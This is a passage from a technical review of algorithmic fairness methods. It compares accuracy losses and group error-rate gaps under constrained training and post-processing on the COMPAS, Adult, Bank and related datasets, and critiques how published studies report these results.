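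They also constrained Adult for race, in its five recorded categories, and then for race and sex together. Accuracy again fell modestly, and the groups' rates became nearly equal, except for the racial category "Other", which has only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance well.

### Equal error rates on COMPAS

For COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues constrained error rates instead of the rate of positive predictions, and published exact figures. They again used five random splits, but this time trained on half of the 5,278 defendants (2,639) and tested on the other half. Race was one of the five features, so these models could treat two defendants differently even if they differed only in race.

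They compared their constraints with the group thresholds of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which adjust an ordinary logistic regression after training. The unconstrained model was 13.8 points above the baseline, and the last column gives the share of that gain that each method lost.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points | |
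| Constraint on false positives | 66.0% | 6 points | 14 points | 6% |
| Constraint on false negatives | 66.2% | 3 points | 10 points | 4% |
| Constraint on both | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points | 5% |
| Thresholds for equal false positives | 65.9% | 2 points | 8 points | 7% |
| Thresholds for equal false negatives | 65.3% | 6 points, reversed | 1 point | 11% |
| Thresholds for both | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point | 17% |

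Constraining both error rates removed most of the false positive gap and nearly two thirds of the false negative gap, while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 18 more mistakes in a test set of 2,639. White defendants who went on to be rearrested were still 11 points more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk prediction. Closing the gaps almost completely lowered accuracy by over three times as much. Accuracy also fell faster as the gap narrowed when only the thresholds were adjusted. The first 0.9 points of lost accuracy reduced the false negative gap from 30 points to 8, and removing most of the remaining gap lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points.

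Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small training set, which makes the covariance hard to estimate. The formula's flaw when base rates differ may be an equally important cause, and more data would not remove a gap caused by that flaw. Even at zero covariance, the formula could leave a false positive gap of about 6 points when the white false positive rate is 20%, and a false negative gap of about 13 points when the Black false negative rate is 40%. With only the matching constraint applied, the measured gaps were 6 and 10 points, in the same directions.

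COMPAS was also a favourable case because its two error-rate gaps run in opposite directions. Shifting some high-risk predictions from Black to white defendants therefore narrows both, so every constraint in the table on one error rate also reduced the gap in the other.

The constraints behave differently when one group is harder to predict and so has higher rates of both errors. Zafar and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial cases in which one group had a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 26%, compared with 8% and 12% for the other group. Constraining only the false negative rate widened the gap in false positive rates from 25 percentage points to 55. Constraining both error rates, without using group membership in the decision, lowered accuracy from 80% to 69%. The small loss on COMPAS would therefore be a poor guide to datasets where one group is harder to predict.

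The published figures for the constrained COMPAS models give only the gaps between groups, so readers cannot tell whether the false positive gap closed because fewer Black defendants were wrongly labelled high risk or because more white defendants were. In the second case, the constraint would have levelled down on COMPAS too, where the possible consequence is jail rather than a missed sales call.

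### Equal rates of positive predictions in 2026

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) report demographic parity results for all three datasets in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. They mainly study how an organisation can choose among several models while cases are still arriving. To test this, they split each dataset once, trained 18 classifiers on 60% of the rows, and measured each one's accuracy and demographic parity gap on the other 40%.

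Five of the 18 models are logistic regressions. One is ordinary, and the other four add a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities, with weights of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The sensitive attribute is race on Adult (white or non-white) and COMPAS (Black or white), and marital status on Bank (married or not). None of the five models uses it to make predictions. The table gives each model's accuracy and gap, with the share of the gain lost in brackets.

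| Penalty weight | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Bank accuracy | Bank gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.43% | 9.15 | 91.10% | 1.77 | 67.05% | 26.20 |
| 3 | 85.13% (3%) | 3.56 | 91.14% (none) | 1.37 | 66.00% (7%) | 19.15 |
| 10 | 84.77% (7%) | 1.23 | 91.07% (1%) | 0.85 | 63.49% (25%) | 15.04 |
| 30 | 84.49% (10%) | 0.35 | 91.01% (4%) | 0.33 | 61.51% (39%) | 13.07 |
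| 100 | 84.37% (11%) | 0.74 | 90.80% (13%) | 0.00 | 57.53% (67%) | 6.39 |

On Adult, giving up a tenth of the model's gain in accuracy nearly closes the gap between white and non-white people. As the theory predicts, the early reductions in the gap lowered accuracy least. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points for each point of gap removed over the first 5.6 points, and by about 0.3 for each point over the last 0.9, between weights 10 and 30. Raising the weight from 30 to 100 lowered accuracy and also widened the gap slightly, which can happen because the penalty acts on mean probabilities and not on decisions.

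Bank had little disparity to remove between married and unmarried clients, whose positive prediction rates differed by less than two points before any penalty. By contrast, the age groups that Zafar and colleagues used have base rates 24 points apart. Even a gap of less than two points could break the four-fifths rule, because positive predictions are rare on Bank. Removing the gap entirely lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, about an eighth of the model's improvement over the baseline.

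Constraining the model reduces accuracy far more on COMPAS. With the heaviest penalty, the model lost two thirds of its gain and still had a gap of 6 points.

The contrast arises partly because the datasets differ in how many predictions have to change. A developer who could use the sensitive attribute could close the gap by changing predictions only for members of the smaller group, which would affect 1.3% of people on Adult, 0.7% on Bank and 10.4% on COMPAS. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of predictions changed, so parity on Adult or Bank, with these sensitive attributes, never required a large loss of accuracy.

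The same arithmetic shows that the accuracy loss on COMPAS was larger than necessary. The heaviest penalty narrowed the gap by 19.8 points. Relabelling 166 of the roughly 836 white defendants in the test set from low to high risk would have narrowed it by the same amount. If all 166 had originally been labelled correctly, accuracy would have fallen by 7.8 points, less than the 9.5 that the penalised model lost. If the developer had picked them at random from the white defendants labelled low risk, about a third of whom are rearrested, the loss would have been closer to 3 points.

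Most of the 9.5 points therefore reflects the method used to pursue parity. The model could not use race, so it could narrow the gap only by changing how it weighted features such as prior offences, which also help predict rearrest for everyone. The penalty itself seems to have been an inefficient way to narrow the gap. Kher and colleagues tested gradient boosted trees, a more flexible model, and moved the single threshold applied to everyone. At one setting this gave 58.4% accuracy and a 6.1-point gap, both better than with the heaviest penalty, again without using race. They chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours the trees. A court forbidden to use race would face the first problem with any method, but it would not have to use this penalty.

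### The most accurate model on COMPAS

Kher and colleagues deliberately biased two of their 18 COMPAS models, which have gaps of 43 and 71 points. Among the other 16, ordinary logistic regression has both the highest accuracy and the widest gap. This pattern may not be a trade-off between accuracy and equality, although it resembles one.

However, the lead in accuracy is only one correct prediction among 2,112 defendants. A decision tree with three levels of questions scored 67.00%, and its gap was 2.3 points narrower. A developer would have good reason to prefer the tree, which has no fairness constraint.

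The pattern also doesn't hold on Adult. An unconstrained random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached 86.5% accuracy, higher than logistic regression, and had a narrower gap (7.5 points). Gradient boosted trees reached 87.5%, about two points above logistic regression. Choosing logistic regression therefore reduced accuracy on Adult more than bringing it close to racial parity did.

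### When nobody has recorded the group

Lin and Booth's method, which estimates an unrecorded sensitive attribute from other features, seems to lose even less accuracy on COMPAS. Over five random splits, with 70% of the data for training, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8% and the equalized odds gap, here the larger of the true and false positive rate gaps, fell from 24.2 points to 13.0. Their data had 11,750 records, over twice the usual number, so the 53.0% baseline may not apply. If it did, the 0.3-point loss in accuracy would be 2% of the unconstrained model's gain over the baseline. With a baseline of 65%, it would be 10%.

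On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the constraint lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 83.7% and the equalized odds gap from 4.6 points to 2.5. Lin and Booth describe this as a loss of about 1% relative to the best-performing alternatives, but in their table the constrained model is 1.9 points less accurate than the unconstrained model and 2.4 points less accurate than the best alternative. The 1.9-point loss is 18% of the gain over the baseline. The standard deviation of accuracy across splits was 3.9 points, about twice the loss.

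Their demographic parity figures should be read with more caution. The gap appears to fall from 8.9 points to 5.8 on Adult and from 17.1 to 13.2 on COMPAS, but the two numbers in each pair may not measure the same thing. For their own method, the column reports a substitute called mean distance, which compares the estimated groups instead of the real ones. The starting gap on Adult is also less than half the 20-point difference in recorded incomes between men and women, so this model had less disparity to remove than one that reproduced that difference.

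It is unclear whether the method worked by identifying the groups. Given one Black and one non-Black defendant at random, it would assign the Black defendant the higher probability of being Black 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Adult, the figure for sex was 70%. Yet a constrained model that used defendants' actual race left a larger equalized odds gap on COMPAS, 15.4 points. The difference is within the variation between splits, but it gives no evidence that accurate estimates of race reduced the gap. The method may instead weaken features such as age and the commercial COMPAS score, which would bring the groups' predictions closer together even if the estimated groups were wrong.

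### Accuracy against the recorded label

All these losses are measured against the recorded label, so on COMPAS a constraint can lower accuracy on arrests while improving predictions of reoffending. Suppose that 5% of the white defendants with no new arrest, about 64 people, had reoffended without being caught. A constrained model that moved all 64 from low to high risk would lose 1.2 points of measured accuracy, more than the whole loss under the constraint on both error rates, even though all 64 new predictions would be correct about reoffending. The experiments cannot distinguish this case from one in which the constraint made the model worse.

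The test rows also come from the same place and period as the training rows, so the accuracy losses apply to a population with the same mix of groups. In the Broward County data, the smaller group is 40% of defendants, so closing a 26-point gap means relabelling about 10% of all defendants. In a county where that group was 10% of defendants, closing the same gap would mean relabelling 2.6%, and the accuracy loss could be a quarter as large.

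## Experiments that change the metric

Accuracy losses on COMPAS ranged from less than one point to 9.5 points, partly because researchers were reducing different disparities. Some experiments isolate this effect by keeping the data and model type fixed and changing only the disparity metric.

### When closing one gap closes or widens another

Before turning to COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues tested their constraints on artificial data. Each dataset has 10,000 people, split equally between two groups, with two numerical features per person. Half of each group has a positive outcome, so the base rates are equal and any gap in error rates comes from the features.

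In one dataset, the groups are alike except that one group's values for one feature are 3 units higher. A model that relies on this feature gives members of that group higher scores regardless of their actual outcomes. The group therefore has a higher false positive rate (30% against 14%) but a lower false negative rate (12% against 31%), so the gaps in the two error rates have opposite signs.

Another is the "uneven" dataset from the previous section, in which one group is harder to predict. The average positive and the average negative are only 3.2 units apart in that group and 7.6 units apart in the other. The harder group has more false positives and more false negatives, so the gaps have the same sign.

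Zafar and colleagues constrained logistic regressions that could not use group membership, and the table shows the results. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the second group has the higher rate.

| Dataset | Constraint | Accuracy | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | None | 78% | −16 | 19 |
| Shifted | Either error rate, or both | 75% | −1 | 1 |
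| Uneven | None | 80% | 25 | 14 |
| Uneven | False positives | 77% | 0 | 19 |
| Uneven | False negatives | 77% | 55 | 4 |
| Uneven | Both | 69% | −1 | 6 |

On the shifted data, lowering one group's scores relative to the other's closes both gaps, so the developer can target either one. On the uneven data, giving the harder group more positive predictions catches more of its positives but also adds false positives. Constraining false negatives alone also widened the demographic parity gap, from about 5 points to 25.

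The rates imply that closing both gaps on the uneven data lowered accuracy in both groups, from 90% to about 70% in the easier group and from about 70% to 68% in the harder one.

COMPAS resembles the shifted data. The unconstrained model is almost equally accurate for Black and white defendants, so neither group is much harder to predict. But the average score is 13 points higher for Black defendants, which produces more false positives and fewer false negatives among them. Comparing accuracy by group is therefore a useful first check on a new dataset. If two groups have equal base rates and equal accuracy, a group with a higher false positive rate must also have a lower false negative rate.

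Access to the sensitive attribute also changes the result. On another artificial dataset, the unconstrained model was 85% accurate, and the groups differed only in their false positive rates, which were 25% and 6%. A constraint on false positives nearly closed this gap and left the false negative rates equal, but accuracy fell to 80%. When the model could also use group membership, the constraint closed the gap and accuracy stayed at 85%, but a 25-point gap opened in the false negative rates. If only false positives were reported, this last model would appear fair with no loss of accuracy.

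### The price of fairness

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) compares group fairness with individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. For yes-or-no outcomes, its penalties are based on the difference in raw scores between two people with the same outcome, one from each group. The individual penalty averages the squared differences, while the group penalty squares the average difference. If the difference is +2 in one pair and −2 in another, the individual penalty is 4 and the group penalty is zero, because the differences cancel. A hybrid penalty lets differences cancel only among people with the same outcome.

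They define the price of fairness as

PoF(α) = (lowest error with a penalty of at most α times the unconstrained model's) / (unconstrained model's error)

where the error is the mean squared error. A price of 1.05 at α = 0.5 means that halving the penalty raises the error by 5%.

They ran linear or logistic regressions on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS (with violent reoffending as the label), Taiwanese credit card defaults, law students' bar exam results, prison sentences, and crime rates in US communities. The price of fairness stayed low on COMPAS and the sentencing data but rose steadily on the law school and community crime data. On the credit card data, tightening the group or hybrid penalty raised the price substantially, while the price of individual fairness was much more stable. On the sentencing and community crime data, the price rose similarly under each penalty.

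For any single model, the group penalty can't exceed the individual one, so a given limit on unfairness should be easier to meet under group fairness. Group fairness did reduce accuracy less on most of the datasets, but on COMPAS and the credit card data it sometimes reduced accuracy more when the limit was strict. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the group penalty led them to choose stronger limits on the size of the weights. For the same reason, fitting a separate model for each group rarely helped on new data, although in theory it should never hurt.

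The low price of fairness on COMPAS may partly reflect how little any model improves on a constant prediction there. Giving everyone the same score brings all three penalties to zero, so the price can never exceed the error of a constant prediction divided by the error of the model. For the usual COMPAS label, a constant prediction has an error of 0.249, so the price for a model with an error of 0.21 cannot exceed 1.19. On Adult, the price for a model with an error of 0.10 could reach 1.87.

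Like the decision boundary covariance, the penalties depend on the scale of the raw scores, so halving every weight reduces all three to a quarter of their value. Berk and colleagues add that the price of fairness measures relative improvement, so one metric can have a higher price than another even when its absolute unfairness is smaller.

### Which metrics move together

The choice of metric would matter less if most metrics rose and fell together. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, examined how metrics move together across many methods and five datasets, including Adult and two versions of COMPAS. They found two clusters, one containing the difference and the ratio of positive prediction rates, and the other containing measures based on error rates. The share of people with a negative prediction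 who turn out positive unexpectedly moved with the first cluster, although it is an error rate.

Friedler and colleagues also found that the error-rate measures rose and fell with accuracy, and they suggest that the trade-off with accuracy mainly concerns demographic parity. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because their group measures include averages over the groups as well as comparisons between them, and the average true positive rate measures accuracy, not disparity. On COMPAS, closing the gaps in error rates did lower accuracy, by up to 2.3 points.

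Later studies measured how much each metric changes when a developer applies a fairness method. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that changes in the average equalized odds gap have a correlation of 0.91 with changes in the equal opportunity gap and 0.87 with changes in the demographic parity gap. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) also found positive correlations among these three metrics. *Fair Enough* (2021) sorted 26 metrics into seven clusters using seven datasets, so agreement among fairness metrics is far from complete.

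Some of this agreement is built into the formulas. The equal opportunity gap is one of the two numbers in the average equalized odds gap. Demographic parity also contains both error-rate gaps, since for groups a and b with base rates pₐ and p_b,

parity gap = pₐ × (TPR gap) + (1 − pₐ) × (FPR gap) + (pₐ − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and each gap is group a minus group b. For the unconstrained COMPAS model, the first two terms supply 24 of the 27 points. A method that closes both error-rate gaps there also removes most of the parity gap.

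The last term remains even when the error rates are equal, and it grows as the model improves. If the true positive rate is 30 points above the false positive rate, the term is about 4 points on COMPAS. On Adult, with a 50-point difference between those rates, it would be about 10 points. Agreement between parity and equalized odds on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on a dataset with a larger difference in base rates, or with a better model. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) uses linear relations between the metrics to show graphically where they conflict.

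The gap in overall accuracy is the exception. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study*, its changes had no consistent relationship with those of any other metric. COMPAS illustrates why. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying metrics that cannot all hold exactly. Chouldechova's equation allows such a compromise on COMPAS, with these rates:

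| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap | Gap without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 61% | 5 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate | 29% | 23% | 5 points | 18 points |
| False negative rate | 48% | 42% | 5 points | 30 points |
| Positive predictions | 41% | 37% | 4 points | 27 points |
| Accuracy | 61% | 69% | 8 points | 1 point |

Four of the gaps shrink to about 5 points, but the accuracy gap grows from 1 to 8 points, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Overall accuracy would be 64.5%, about 2 points below the unconstrained model.

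Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, found more conflict between metrics when they trained small neural networks on weighted mixtures of two. One metric compared average predictions between groups, and the other compared individuals matched on a single feature, such as education on Adult. Improving one often worsened the other. Accuracy fell more for metrics that were initially further from equality. Their COMPAS results deserve little weight because the unconstrained network was 96.6% accurate on a dataset where other models reach about 67%, probably because a feature that reveals the outcome remained in the data.

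These findings are compatible, because metrics can agree while the gaps between groups are large and conflict once the gaps are small. On COMPAS, setting a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates narrowed both error-rate gaps. Setting the thresholds to equalize false negative rates instead nearly closed the false negative gap but reversed the false positive gap.

### Where the unfairness goes

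Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity ties imbalance and miscalibration to a model's squared error. They tested it on Adult, Bank, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, first by training logistic regressions and three kinds of tree-based model with more and more features. As the error fell, total unfairness fell almost exactly as the identity predicts, although the proportions of imbalance and miscalibration changed.

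They then applied a range of fairness methods, including the reductions approach with five different targets and a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. These methods also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. In the penalized logistic regression, a heavier penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total.

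The earlier COMPAS example shows how such a shift affects defendants. The classifier in that example has a false positive rate of 27% and a false negative rate of 45% in both groups, and is 64.5% accurate. Compared with the original COMPAS rates, imbalance falls from 0.018 to zero, but miscalibration rises from 0.010 to 0.029, so the total goes up slightly. Among defendants labelled low risk, the share with a new arrest rises from 34% to 40% for Black defendants and falls from 32% to 28% for white defendants, so a judge would now be mistaken to treat the label as meaning the same thing for both groups.

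Once the scores are calibrated overall, the identity ensures that the parts add up to the predicted total, so the close match in the first experiment mainly confirms that the estimates were sound. The evidence that fairness methods usually lost accuracy is more informative, because the identity doesn't imply that loss. But Elzayn and Goldin recalibrated every model before measuring it, so their results describe the adjusted scores and not necessarily the decisions a developer would have deployed.

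Penalizing imbalance only among people with positive outcomes also reduced imbalance among people with negative outcomes on some datasets. On COMPAS, that imbalance changed so much that it reversed direction, as the false positive gap did under the thresholds for equal false negatives.

### Two models that swap ranks

Zafar and colleagues report COMPAS results for two models that aim for equal false negative rates. One is retrained repeatedly, with growing penalties for labelling rearrested white defendants low risk. The other is an ordinary logistic regression with a separate threshold for each group.

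| Metric | Retrained model | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| False positive rate gap | 0 points | 6 points |
| False negative rate gap | 7 points | 1 point |
| Equalized odds, larger gap | 7 points | 6 points |
| Equalized odds, average gap | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Demographic parity gap (estimate) | about 8 points | about 2 points |

The estimates in the last row use the formula above and assume that the true positive rate for white defendants is 30 points above their false positive rate.

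The retrained model is better than the thresholds on false positives but worse on false negatives. Even equalized odds does not give a clear winner, since the thresholds are slightly better on the larger gap and the two tie on the average. If the main concern is jailing people who would not have reoffended, the retrained model is the better choice, and it is also more accurate. A researcher who ranked the two by demographic parity would choose the thresholds.

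The uneven artificial data gives a starker case because two models have the same accuracy, 77%. One has gaps of 0 points in false positives and 19 in false negatives, and the other has gaps of 55 and 4. The second is preferable only if the false-negative gap is all that matters.

### When positive predictions are rare

Differences and ratios of the same rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained gradient boosted trees to predict which borrowers on the Lending Club platform would default. The model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.78 times as often as those in the highest, but the largest gap between any two quarters was 2.4 percentage points because the model flagged few people in any of them. Rates of 3.75% and 1.35% would produce both figures. The gap is well within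 a common research convention that accepts differences below 10 points, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.36, far below four-fifths.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. On a set of agricultural loans, Narla applied group thresholds intended to equalize the rates. The ratio between partnerships and corporations rose from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity, but the largest gap between business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The thresholds also raised the share of predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only about 5% of the loans actually defaulted.

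Much of that rise probably came from changing the goal. The original models used the standard threshold, whereas the software chose the new models to maximize balanced accuracy, which favours flagging more people when defaults are rare. Narla did not run an unconstrained model with the same goal, so the effect of the goal cannot be separated from that of the constraint. On Lending Club, the ratio fell to 0.97 because the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter. This brought low-income borrowers to parity but made them about ten times as likely to be flagged as before.

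The choice of groups can also reverse a result. Narla measured the demographic parity gap on COMPAS between the highest and lowest of six racial groups, one of which had only one person in the test set and another only seven. Setting a separate threshold for each group widened this gap for a logistic regression from 54.5 points to 71.4. Among groups with at least 30 people, the same thresholds narrowed the gap from 38.5 points to 18.7.

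### What a paper needs to report

The confusion matrix for each group, before and after the constraint, is the most useful result a paper can publish. With two groups, that is 16 numbers, which a reader can use to calculate accuracy, every gap in error rates, precision and positive predictions, and both versions of equalized odds. A reader can also see whether the gap closed because one group did better or the other did worse.

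Friedler and colleagues recommend a smaller set of metrics, with error rates for each class and either the difference or the ratio of positive prediction rates. If a paper also gives each group's size and base rate, a reader can rebuild each group's confusion matrix from that group's error rates. Counts are safer than rates when positive predictions are rare, because a rate rounded to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

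The paper must also state which class it codes as positive, how it formed the groups, and whether the model uses the sensitive attribute. It must state the threshold rule too, because switching from accuracy to balanced accuracy can change the results as much as a fairness constraint. To check claims about calibration, a reader needs the number of people, the average score and the observed outcome rate in each score band, separately for each group, which a confusion matrix doesn't provide.

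## Comparisons between methods

A developer can narrow a gap between groups without constraining the training, by training the model for accuracy alone and adjusting its decisions afterwards. This is called post-processing. Constrained training is a good way to reduce a disparity only if it loses less accuracy than this simpler method, or if the developer has another reason to avoid post-processing.

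### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro described the standard form of post-processing in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The method requires a sample of people with their scores, groups and recorded outcomes, and uses no other features.

Lowering the threshold for one group gives more of its members positive predictions, which raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The group's ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points. With such randomisation, the group can reach any point between the diagonal and its curve.

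Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so their shared point on the ROC plot must lie where their two regions overlap. The developer picks the point in the overlap with the fewest errors, or with the least total harm if one kind of error is worse than the other. When one group's curve lies below the other's, the best shared point is on the lower curve, and the better-predicted group can reach it only if the method makes some decisions about that group at random. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match, so each group can stay on its own curve without random decisions.

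The method also works with yes-or-no predictions alone, but less well. With the yes-or-no predictions of Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained COMPAS model, the most accurate point that both groups can reach is a false positive rate of 21% and a true positive rate of 42%. Reaching it requires changing a random 39% of Black defendants' high-risk predictions to low risk and a random 5% of white defendants' low-risk predictions to high risk, which lowers accuracy from 66.6% to 61.5%. With scores, the developer can start with the people nearest the threshold, whose predictions were the least certain. Zafar and colleagues' group thresholds, which used scores, kept accuracy at 64.5%.

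Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better features. This is plausible for a lender, which loses money on bad predictions, but less convincing for a court. In the yes-or-no example, about 84 white defendants would get a high-risk label at random, and they would bear the burden until someone improved the model.

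The main theoretical support for group thresholds is a proof that applying them to the best possible score gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds. If the score is close to the best, the classifier is too. Constrained training can therefore beat group thresholds only when the original score is some way from the best, as a logistic regression's score might be.

### Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing study

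For years, researchers proposed more elaborate methods and reported that these beat group thresholds. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two common mistakes in those comparisons. First, researchers usually set group thresholds to close the gap between groups completely, a stricter requirement than most training methods meet. Second, the methods started from different underlying models, so a more accurate result could simply reflect a better model.

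To correct the first mistake, they wrote a version of the threshold method that allows a gap between groups of up to a chosen size, r. It picks a point for each group within that group's own region, minimising total errors while keeping the groups within r of each other on both error rates. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves in seconds. Allowing even a small gap can remove the need for randomisation. In one of their examples, every group could stay on the edge of its own region when r was 5 points.

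Unprocessing helps compare fairness methods that were applied to different underlying models. It takes the scores of a fairness-constrained model and chooses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the fairness gap between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a constrained neural network is 80% accurate and a logistic regression with group thresholds is 78% accurate at the same gap. If unprocessing raises the network to 85%, and the logistic regression was 82% accurate before adjustment, then the network had better scores to begin with, and its lead is little evidence that its fairness method is better. Unprocessing can undo a shift of one group's scores relative to another's, but it can't restore information that the constraint removed, for example by shrinking the weight on prior offences.

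The study covered 20 combinations of model and fairness method. Four were ordinary models: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosted trees. The others added one of five fairness methods:

- learned fair representations, which re-encode the features to hide group membership (four combinations);
- the correlation remover, which subtracts the part of each feature that group membership predicts (four);
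- the randomised version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach (four);
- its grid search version (three);
- FairGBM, a constrained form of boosted trees (one).

Cruz and Hardt trained each combination 50 times with different settings, which produced 1,000 models per experiment. They ran 11 experiments on six datasets, for a total of 11,000 models. Five datasets came from a 2018 US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the sixth was a medical survey of 49,075 people. Race was the sensitive attribute in every experiment. They used each census dataset once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest.

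Each experiment had four steps:

1. Train the 1,000 models on one part of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on a second part, and pick the single most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Set group thresholds on that model's scores for every permitted gap, in steps of one point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on a third part.

In every experiment, the one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every gap size, within the 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting the thresholds added little to the training time, while the reductions approach took at least ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

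Fairness methods may still help. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method, either the correlation remover or grid search. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method had produced better scores, and suggest that extra computation may be one reason. A developer could therefore include such models among the candidates, choose the most accurate, and then set the thresholds.

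The best model was always a form of boosted trees. On the census tasks, no model based on logistic regression came close to the best models' combination of high accuracy and small gaps between groups. A developer free to choose the model would gain more by changing it than by changing how it is constrained.

### The same comparison within logistic regression

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its measurement problems, and replaced Adult with a larger, newer census dataset. Their confidence intervals were widest on the medical survey, and they suspect that scores are further from the best possible on small datasets. COMPAS has about a ninth as many people as that survey, so their result may not hold for COMPAS.

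Zafar and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. On COMPAS, the model trained with their constraint on both error rates was 66.1% accurate, 1.6 points better than thresholds set to equalize both rates. But the constraint was much looser, leaving gaps of 3 and 11 points in the two rates, compared with 1 point each for the thresholds. If a court instead applied the thresholds for equal false positives to a random 86% of defendants and the unconstrained model to the rest, accuracy would be 66.0%, with gaps of 4 and 11 points. At similar strictness, the constraint's lead is therefore about a tenth of a point, or two or three defendants in a test set of 2,639. Both methods used race in their decisions, so access to race gave neither an advantage.

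New methods are still published without a comparison to group thresholds. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a new fairness penalty for training neural networks only with four other training penalties. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the new penalty gave 83.3% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 2.4 percentage points, while a simple parity penalty gave 82.4% and 1.3 points, so neither was better on both measures. The paper also plots accuracy against the gap across a range of settings, which is a better test, and there the new penalty did best among the penalties compared.

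### If the law forbids group thresholds

Group thresholds use each person's group at decision time, which may be unlawful disparate treatment in employment or lending. Cruz and Hardt show that thresholds are the best choice for someone allowed to use them, but their study doesn't establish what a lender should do if it isn't allowed to consider race. The strongest practical argument for Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint is that it needs each person's group only in training.

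The study also measured fairness only by equalized odds, taking the larger of the two gaps. The threshold theory of Zeng and colleagues suggests a similar result for demographic parity, at least when the scores are close to the true probabilities. There is less reason to expect a similar result for predictive parity, since the best rule under that constraint may select the least promising people in a group.

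Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a form of post-processing that does not require a person's actual group. It uses the trained model to compute two probabilities, one as if the person belonged to each group, and averages them. Suppose the model is a logistic regression in which race has weight w. If a white defendant's raw score is s, a Black defendant with the same record has a raw score of s + w. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the average of the two probabilities is above one half exactly when s + w/2 is above zero. With the usual threshold of one half, CAFP therefore makes the same decisions as the original model with race deleted from the formula and half its weight added to the constant.

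CAFP can remove only the part of a gap that comes from using race directly, so any part that comes through prior offences or age will stay.

### Why accuracy fell to 62% on COMPAS

Arévalo and Oliva compared CAFP with two older kinds of post-processing, equalized odds (as Hardt and colleagues describe it) and reject option classification, which changes predictions near the decision boundary in favour of the disadvantaged group. Their results for logistic regression on COMPAS were as follows.

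| Method | Accuracy | Average odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Uses race at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 20.3 points | 23.6 points | Yes |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 62.0% | 0.2 points | 3.3 points | Yes |
| Reject option | 65.4% | 1.2 points, reversed | 2.2 points | Yes |
| CAFP | 66.5% | 13.1 points | 16.3 points | No |

They call CAFP the most effective method in the comparison, but it left nearly two thirds of the average odds gap. The reject option can again be loosened by using it for only a random third of defendants, which would leave the same 13-point gap as CAFP with an accuracy of 66.2%. This would shrink CAFP's lead in accuracy from 1.1 points to 0.3, although CAFP would still have the advantage of not needing each defendant's race.

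Equalized odds post-processing probably lost 4.6 points of accuracy because the software worked from yes-or-no predictions and changed some of them at random. The calculation above for Zafar and colleagues' model gave 61.5% accuracy for that version, close to the 62.0% here. Strictness does not explain the loss, since the reject option brought the average gap almost as close to zero and lost only 1.2 points. Group thresholds on scores, at 64.5%, would have been a stronger baseline.

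A second study, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), found the same pattern on COMPAS, averaging results over four kinds of model, including logistic regression. With race as the attribute, equalized odds post-processing lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.5%. The paper describes the method as modifying output labels, which again suggests that it used the yes-or-no version. With the reject option, accuracy was 63.8%, but the average gap was 4.8 points, compared with 3.0 after equalized odds post-processing.

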